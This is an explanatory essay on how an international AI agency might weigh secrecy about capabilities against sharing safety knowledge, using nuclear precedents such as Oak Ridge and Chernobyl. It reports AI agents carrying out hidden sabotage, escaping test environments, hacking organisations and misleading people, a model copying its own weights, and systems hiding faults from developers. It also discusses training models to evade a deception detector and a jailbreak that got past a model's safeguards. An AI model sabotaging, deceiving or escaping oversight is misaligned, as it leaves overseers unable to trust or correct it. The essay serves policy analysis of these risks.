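# Secrecy for nonproliferation and openness of safety knowledge in international AI institutions

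## Why would one AI agency want both secrecy and openness?

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Discussion centers on two dangers: misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. To reduce misuse, an agency has reason to pursue nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups, and so to restrict knowledge of how to build dangerous systems. To reduce the risk of losing control, it has reason to share whatever helps developers keep their systems safe, even with developers in rival states. An agency with both jobs needs a way to decide which knowledge to restrict and which to share.

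A case from October 2026 illustrates the choice. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) described a new deception detector built at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The detector reads a model's internal activity and flags statements that the model represents as false, including some lies that nobody could spot from the text alone. The team tested it on Chinese and American open-weight models, whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It caught AI agents carrying out hidden sabotage at least as well as most monitors that read only the agents' visible actions, and far more cheaply. The team publicly released the training data and the trained detectors.

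Suppose the researchers had first asked an international agency who should have the detector. The agency's mailing list might include two laboratories that would use it differently. One, in a rival country, could use it to catch its own model sabotaging the laboratory's work, which would make people everywhere a little safer. A less scrupulous laboratory could train a model against the detector until it no longer caught the model's lies.

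### Two dangers, two rules about information

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, classes scams, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons as malicious use. In each case, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system as a tool. The argument for secrecy is that capability knowledge (knowledge that helps someone build a more powerful AI system or use one to do harm) gives hostile people the means to act. The agency cannot reliably identify hostile recipients in advance, and even a trustworthy recipient can suffer a theft or a change of government. Each new holder of this knowledge therefore adds some chance of harm, so the agency should keep the number of holders small.

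Model weights are the clearest example of information whose risk varies enormously with who holds it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers who publish weights lose sight of how people use the model, and that malicious users can remove its safety features. Published weights also can't be recalled. But the framework points out that the largest open-weight models take serious resources and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. An amateur whose computer can't run the model adds almost no risk.

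Loss of control is harder to define. The 2026 Safety Report, whose wording *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree and cites a scale from Apollo Research that runs from deviations, which do harm without national consequences, through severe damage that people can still contain, to permanent losses of control. The wider sense is more useful for an agency that collects records of failures, because developers can learn from small failures before a large one happens. They already have failures to learn from. The Safety Report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for the extreme scenarios. Ten months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues pointed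 to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.

A developer can cause harm by accident, through ignorance, haste or bad luck, and a system that escapes in one country can reach computers in every other. Safety knowledge, which helps people prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system, makes such accidents less likely. Any capable developer who lacks it therefore adds risk for everyone, including the people who withheld it. Safety knowledge should go to every developer who could build a dangerous system, including the careless ones, who need it most.

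Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how closely related the two arguments are. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For misuse, if *p* is 1 percent, ten holders of a dangerous capability give a total risk of about 10 percent, and a hundred give 63 percent. The same calculation applies to ten developers who might each lose control of a system. If all ten lack good safety methods and *p* is 5 percent, the total risk is 40 percent. If good methods lower *p* to 1 percent for every developer, the total falls to about 10 percent. If one developer still lacks those methods, the total is 13 percent.

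Secrecy keeps *n* low, and openness lowers *p*. The two policies are compatible unless the same knowledge affects both numbers, as when a safety method also makes powerful systems easier to build and so brings in new developers. The formula also makes the large assumption that developers who feel safer do not respond by taking bigger risks.

The case for openness has support in both the United States and China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University, all writing in a personal capacity. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often a matter of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception could cover most safety research, because developers do much of their safety work on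 their own unreleased models, with training methods they guard as trade secrets.

### The kinds of knowledge at stake

Safety knowledge is mainly of three kinds. One is alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This technique also made models more useful, an early case of capability spillover (a gain in capability that comes as a side effect of safety research). Whether AI systems can be made safer without also becoming more capable is disputed.

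Evaluation methods test what an AI system can do or tends to do. A test consists of tasks, a way of scoring them, and usually elicitation, which means methods for getting a model's best performance. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may hide their capabilities, and knowing how to get around this is also safety knowledge. The FAR.AI detector fits best in this category, although it can also monitor a model in everyday use.

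Incident data record what an AI system did when something went wrong and what causes were found. A useful record would let another developer check for the same fault by describing what permissions the system had, what it did with them, and which safeguard failed. Little of this information is public. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) noted in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the existing databases rely on news articles and that countries still lacked a common definition of an AI incident.

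On the capability side, model weights are the most complete thing a developer can lose, because whoever has them can run and alter the model without understanding how it was made. Training methods are less immediately useful, because the recipient still needs chips, data and skilled staff, but they let the recipient build the next model as well as copy the last one. Hazardous domain knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen or which flaw opens a piece of software, is dangerous even without AI. AI safety researchers handle it because they have to write tests for it.

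Facts about what a model can do can also help both defenders and attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. A hospital's security staff would take that as a reason to hurry, but an attacker would learn that the approach works and is worth paying for. A fact this short is also much harder to contain than model weights, which a developer can keep on guarded machines.

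Sharing safety knowledge with a rival carries its own risks, and Bucknall and colleagues list four. Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other secrets (such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure), or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. Most of these risks are low for the FAR.AI detector, which reads a model without making it more capable and required no state secrets to build. Sabotage is a greater concern because the team has invited other researchers to add examples to the training data, and a hostile contributor could add ones that teach the detector to overlook a certain sort of lie. Publishing still looks like the right decision, provided that somebody checks the contributed examples.

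### The nuclear model

Most proposals for an AI agency start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an "IAEA for AI" that would promote research and share benefits while also setting safeguards and checking compliance. The IAEA is an attractive template partly because training the largest AI models takes huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, by Belfield's count, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, appeal to the precedents of nuclear weapons, whose designs governments guard, and infectious diseases, whose outbreaks governments are supposed to report.

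The IAEA does both kinds of work. Its Statute authorises it to run safeguards against military use, and also to set safety standards and encourage the exchange of information on peaceful uses. Separate departments do this work under separate budget programmes. The *Department of Safeguards* checks whether states with safeguards agreements have diverted nuclear material from peaceful use or are hiding any. It compares what each state declares with inspection results, environmental samples and other evidence. The *Department of Nuclear Safety and Security* deals with the harmful effects of radiation from unsafe acts and security breaches. It writes standards and sends experts to review how countries apply them. The IAEA's *Snapshot* of its work counts more than 1,200 safety and security missions.

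The IAEA restricts the information it gathers through safeguards, but it means safety information to be shared. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, its template for safeguards agreements, requires the agency to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns while carrying out an agreement and, with narrow exceptions, bars it from passing what it learns to any other state. For safety, the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* collect accounts of events at power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities, each with an analysis of the cause and the lessons drawn. The power-plant system dates from 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022. Each country names authorised users who submit the reports and pass them on, so the reports are not published to the world. Under the Statute, members should in general provide whatever information they themselves judge helpful,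 so little sharing is compulsory.

The IAEA sorts information largely by how it was obtained. It keeps inspectors' findings confidential and shares what members volunteer with other members. An AI agency would struggle to copy this approach, because an inspector examining how a company trains a model might find an alignment technique that a careless developer elsewhere needs. Under a clause like the one in the IAEA's template, the inspector would have to keep it confidential.

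Nuclear safeguards have another advantage because they track physical material, and sharing a report on a faulty reactor valve doesn't give anyone plutonium. A bomb requires that material, so secrecy about nuclear knowledge has never been the only barrier to building one. With AI, the dangerous object can itself be a file. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the supply of advanced chips, which is why Belfield builds the whole scheme on them. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less well motivated if better algorithms or training spread across many sites weakened the link between chips and capability.

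### Where the contrast breaks down

So far misuse has gone with secrecy and loss of control with openness. In practice each danger calls for some of both.

If a criminal group uses an AI system to find a flaw in software that hospitals in dozens of countries run, keeping the AI model secret no longer helps. The hospitals need a corrected version and a warning that it is urgent. For this reason, the *Singapore Consensus* lists faster patching and shared reports of serious AI-enabled attacks among its priorities against cyber misuse, and recommends wider screening of commercial DNA orders against biological misuse. But warnings about misuse also reach attackers, who can compare the corrected software with the old version, find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. The usual solution is to tell people in order, starting with the software's maker and ending with the public.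 This is a form of tiered access, in which different recipients get different amounts of the same information at different times.

Preventing loss of control also requires some secrecy. A developer who hosts a model can monitor it, update its safeguards, withdraw access or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The same is true of a stolen copy. The thief gets the model without the people and software that were monitoring it, and may lose control of it without meaning any harm. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would also escape the developer's controls, so security that stops spies from taking the weights would also help stop the model from doing so. In September 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined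 by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

But keeping all weights secret would limit what researchers can learn about safety. The FAR.AI detector works by reading a model's internals, and Hollinsworth and colleagues could build and test it on some of the largest open-weight models because Chinese and American developers had published the weights. Under a strict nonproliferation rule, outside researchers would have needed permission to attempt this work.

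For the security of weights, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a finer division between what is kept secret and what is shared. The particular measures that a company uses to protect its weights must stay confidential, but rival states could still write common technical standards for such protection and develop ways for a third party to confirm that a company meets them without seeing the weights. The collaborators would have to discuss only general protocols, since a detailed enough conversation would reveal where the existing protection is weak.

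## What does restricting knowledge about AI capabilities protect, and what does it cost?

A developer can publish a secret discovery later but cannot make a published one secret again, because files are easy to copy and engineers who have learned a method take it with them to their next employer. This argument for restricting capability knowledge is strongest when nobody yet knows how dangerous the knowledge is. Withholding something harmless delays its publication by some months, which is a smaller harm than the permanent mistake of publishing something that helps people build weapons.

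A lead over competitors can also give a company time for safety work. A company a year ahead can spend part of that year on testing, while one with rivals close behind has to release its next model quickly or lose customers. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and argued that tighter chip controls and action against copying could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. It warned that in a closer race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures before release, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

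Anthropic also had evidence that the companies catching up were less careful. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, tried a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model from 2025, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would profit from the restrictions it recommends, so its estimate of the achievable lead deserves some caution. The leading company could also spend the extra months getting further ahead instead of working on safety.

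### The restricted release of Mythos

Much of the case for secrecy used to rest on abilities that models did not yet have. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

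The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed the danger in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It gave the model exercises in which an attacker must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

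The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended target. It also failed a second simulation, which was built around industrial equipment. About a month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

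Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar tool. For many unfixed flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. The string reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can check that Anthropic had written it by the date the hash was published. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and the company admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October it moved to three levels of access for security professionals, with stronger tools for those who qualify.

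The case for restriction is unusually strong here because the model could do serious harm, the people who needed it first were easy to identify, and the delay had a definite use. But the delay was short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, perhaps without safeguards. It also reported that checking flaws, telling the software's maintainers and installing repairs now took longer than finding the flaws. A year of secrecy does little for organizations that need more than a year to install repairs, as some hospitals might.

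### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

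The public learned the government's reason through a leak. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

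Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If those tests are right, the technique gave foreign intelligence services nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

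A defender of the order could argue, with some force, that one successful bypass makes others more likely and that Mythos 5 was a much more dangerous product than Fable 5. The government might also have known of threats that it could not discuss, but outsiders had no way to judge this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis, and that private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) likewise said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

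Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). In the meantime, the defenders for whom Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available had also lost access to it.

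The episode suggests judging any restriction on capability knowledge by how much the restricted thing adds to what people can already obtain. This is the first criterion in a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting. The scale also covers how many kinds of attack a jailbreak permits, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's own results, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

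### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The developer sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This costs a fraction as much as developing the original model, and it doesn't require seeing the weights or knowing how the original was trained.

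The White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added three more Chinese firms, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies estimated that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They also listed the American models that each firm had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quoted the agencies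 as telling American companies that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext (Associated Press, 2026). The ministry had responded similarly in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry flatly denied the distillation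 while also arguing that companies in both countries practise it widely.

The ministry's defence of distillation as a common practice does not settle whether these six firms did it covertly to their competitors. If the agencies are right, competitors can copy part of any American lead through products on sale to the public. A company can slow the copying by watching for suspicious accounts or limiting who may use its best models, but it cannot stop it entirely while it still wants customers. The copying also spreads capability without the knowledge needed to control it, because a firm that trains on a model's answers doesn't receive the developer's evaluation results, incident records or monitoring tools.

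### Too few people to find the flaws

Secrecy also keeps out people who would have noticed a mistake, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He guessed that a typical new capability already existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to want a longer gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

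During that gap, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on, and would be reluctant to bring in outside experts because any of those experts might leak. Kokotajlo thinks hurried development would produce many faults, most of them visible and fixable. But he expects the system to try to hide at least a few from its developers, and one such fault could be catastrophic in a highly capable system with broad permissions. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that this small group believes is safe. If the system were safe, the same group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

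Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy, because it would start an intense race that the least careful competitor might win. He changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway and that China's government would learn the important facts regardless of what the American public knew. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent because it hid the atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

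This reply works better for some rivals than for others. A state with a large intelligence service may already know what an American laboratory has achieved, but a smaller American company probably doesn't, and neither does a group that releases open-weight models. Publishing a training method could help both a great deal. Kokotajlo's proposals largely avoid this problem. He wants companies to publish the test scores of their best internal models and a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe). He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, while keeping the weights from terrorists.

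He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models, though the range is a guess. Giving ten thousand people access to the strongest model in the world would also create chances for misuse and distillation, so the monitoring would have to be good. A developer that only wants more people to check its reasoning can publish the safety case without giving anyone access to the model.

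The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a related argument in August 2026, calling on AI companies to resume publishing the science behind their models. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how performance improved with computing power, model design and data. Companies now disclose far less. The institute gave the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This technique has driven much recent progress, but outsiders poorly understand how far it can go.

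They also lack the data to settle whether AI systems are speeding up AI research, which matters a great deal for safety. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend in capabilities, but the independent research group Epoch AI had seen no acceleration as of August. The institute wants companies to publish how much of their research AI now does, how they divide computing power between tasks, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. After OpenAI's unreleased models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, the institute noted that neither California's nor New York's AI transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

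The institute believes that most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general science, so publishing it would inform the public and governments without changing the balance between the two countries. It would exempt cutting-edge breakthroughs from publication, particularly those that foreign companies lack. It also opposes legally requiring companies to publish the science and would reserve legal mandates for information about managing risk. But the company decides what counts as a breakthrough, and it has a commercial reason to define the term broadly.

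### Secret rules and what employees may disclose

The US government has also kept its rules for advanced models secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but as of September the administration had not published the framework. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes the result as effectively a secret licensing system, under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Members of Congress and many organisations, including the Center, a left-leaning think tank, had demanded the text, and others had gone to court to obtain it.

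Officials have a plausible reason to keep parts of such a framework secret. A developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and an attacker who knows which abilities the government tests for can look for others that it misses. But that reason doesn't apply to which companies the framework covers, what the government may ask of them or how they can appeal. Reports that the framework exempted Chinese open-weight models were already public, but without the text, readers could not check whether the exemption was justified. Secrecy also made the framework less useful abroad. Before talks with Washington, Chinese state television demanded proof that American rules bound American companies, and American officials could not offer an unpublished document as proof.

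The same conflict can affect individual employees inside companies. A company might dismiss a safety researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules by telling an outside evaluator about a weakness in an unreleased model. The researcher could have broken the rules and still be right that the evaluator needed to know. The Institute for Progress notes that California's AI transparency law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law, but many useful warnings concern smaller faults. Kokotajlo would go further and have companies let employees criticise a safety case in public without prior vetting.

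Outside evaluators rely on a company's staff to tell them what is worth testing, for example which safeguard failed last month or whether the model under test is the one staff use. Employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less, even if the company didn't intend that. But employees could also reveal a training method that is very valuable to a competitor, so it would be unwise to leave each of them to decide alone what to share. The company and the evaluator could settle most of this in advance by agreeing in writing what the evaluator will receive and who decides doubtful cases.

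### Weights, methods and facts

The arguments for secrecy apply most strongly to model weights, because a stolen copy is immediately useful and escapes its developer's controls. Kokotajlo, who argues for openness, still wants to keep weights from terrorists, and the Institute for Progress asks for common security standards against their theft. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines strong protection for weights with mandatory outside testing and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Outside researchers can do much useful testing through monitored access, but work like the FAR.AI lie detector needs deeper access, which a developer with closed weights could give to some researchers on its own machines.

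The case for keeping a training method secret depends on how long the secret will last. If competitors are likely to rediscover the method within six months, secrecy delays them by six months at most, and the delay is useful only if someone uses it to prepare. This supports temporarily withholding a new method that would greatly increase dangerous capabilities, with a set date for reconsidering the decision. There is little reason to withhold methods that every leading laboratory already uses.

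Facts about what a model can do should usually be public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities the same day it refused to release the model, and the AI Security Institute then published its test scores. The news may have encouraged some attackers, but without it few defenders would have known to prepare. Facts that attackers could follow as instructions, such as the location of an unrepaired flaw or the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works, should stay secret until the problem is fixed. Meanwhile, the developer can tell the public that a serious problem exists and how many people it could affect.

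## How did secrecy affect nuclear safety and the spread of nuclear weapons?

Governments have restricted some nuclear knowledge since the early 1940s, and enough of the record is now public to judge some of the results. Secrecy left people in wartime America and the Soviet Union working with dangerous material or machines without knowing what could go wrong. But countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology may have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and spies who broke wartime secrecy probably helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner.

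### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, designed the weapon at Los Alamos in New Mexico and separated the uranium for it at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Army limited what staff at each site knew about the other's work. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium-235, the explosive kind, but not exactly how the bomb worked. Most of the staff there didn't know what they were making. *Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes what followed.

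Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in a sample, but staff there kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to look, against the Army's wishes. He saw workers moving a large bottle of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would. He asked whether it would explode, and they hadn't known that it could. The Army complained that letting information in had only upset everybody.

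The Army had considered the danger and knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but it did not know about the effect of water. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting atom go on to split others. Water slows the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. A chain reaction can therefore start in a solution containing a small fraction of the material in a bomb (Feynman put it at a hundredth) and release enough radiation to kill people nearby. The physicists who understood this had never seen the plant, and the people storing the uranium did not know enough to ask them about it.

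Feynman then inspected the whole plant. In one place he found boxes of uranium stacked in a room, with more boxes on the other side of the wall. The remedies were easy. The staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space out the boxes. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to let uranium build up. A list of rules could have fixed the rooms Feynman had seen, but it would have been much less useful for designing the new plant.

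This is Feynman's own recollection, told long afterwards, and he enjoyed a good story. It also partly supports the colonel's case for secrecy. At Los Alamos, Feynman ran a group that operated calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and it had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the purpose, the group finished nine in three months. Explaining the work could therefore help people build a bomb faster as well as make them safer, as it had at Oak Ridge. But the people at Oak Ridge needed only a limited part of what those at Los Alamos knew, mainly how neutrons behave and how much uranium can safely be kept together, and Feynman could explain that without revealing the bomb's design.

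### The shutdown rods at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, blew up during a test of its electrical systems. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which cooling water runs through channels in a block of graphite. The graphite keeps the chain reaction going by slowing neutrons, while the water mostly absorbs them. If the water boils, less of it remains to absorb neutrons, so the power can rise and boil more water.

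Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they insert all the rods at once. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the channel while the absorber was raised. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. The reaction in the lower part of the core could therefore speed up for the first few seconds, before the absorber had travelled far enough to stop it. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

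This mattered little when many rods were already partway down, because those began absorbing neutrons immediately. But on the night of the accident, the operators had raised nearly all of them. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, reprints a Soviet commission's finding that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, pressing the emergency button would speed up the reaction for eight seconds. An operator pressed it at 01:23:40, and power surge alarms came on three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. According to INSAG-7, the rods were probably decisive, although falling water flow also pushed the power up and nobody may ever know exactly what started the surge.

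Soviet specialists had measured the effect more than two years earlier, in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's reactor 4 itself. The scientists responsible for the design called the effect extremely dangerous. Engineers proposed longer rods and a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but nobody made either change before the accident.

Secrecy alone does not explain this, because the design institute did tell the power stations about the surge. Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list for a letter from the institute dated 2 February 1984, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in a volunteer's translation. Several other recipients are listed only by post-box number, a Soviet method of hiding an organisation's identity. The letter describes the surge as a known phenomenon but adds that it had never appeared when all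 the rods went in together, so a busy director could have read it without alarm. INSAG-7 blames a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and a failure to check whether anyone had acted on the warning.

Officials withheld the truth about an accident that preceded Chernobyl. In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad released radioactive material, and officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A commission from the responsible ministry understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and in 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The operators of other RBMKs never learned the real causes. INSAG-7 concludes that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature and causes of the 1975 accident, which some experts regard as a precursor to the one at Chernobyl.

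The concealment continued after the Chernobyl explosion. By early June 1986 the Soviet government's investigators had reports describing faults in the reactor's design, but in August Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules, and did not mention the role of the rods. They did share data on the reactor's condition, and this incomplete release let outsiders find the fault. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the power surge when they used the data to reconstruct the accident, so they looked for another cause and publicly proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

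Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, later objected in Nuclear Engineering International to the emphasis on what operators should have understood. He argued that a reactor that can explode in ordinary operation should be forbidden, and that explaining its physics to the staff is beside the point. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he was right that a warning is most useful to someone with the power to change the machine. Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry in charge of the reactor's design. Openness in other countries was not enough either, since INSAG-7 notes that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

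### What states and operators share now

Five months after the explosion, states adopted a treaty requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could send dangerous radioactive material across a border. It came into force a month later and has 136 parties, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Because the treaty covers emergencies, it would not have required anyone to report the measurements at Ignalina, which involved no release of radioactive material.

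Reports of smaller faults go through the incident reporting system, which the NEA set up before Chernobyl and now runs with the IAEA. Its original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, call for reports on near-misses, design deficiencies that could disable a safety function, and faults with implications for similar plants. The Ignalina discovery would have qualified, but the Soviet Union did not belong to the OECD. A short account is due within a month and a full one normally within three months. The NEA then has three working days to forward it.

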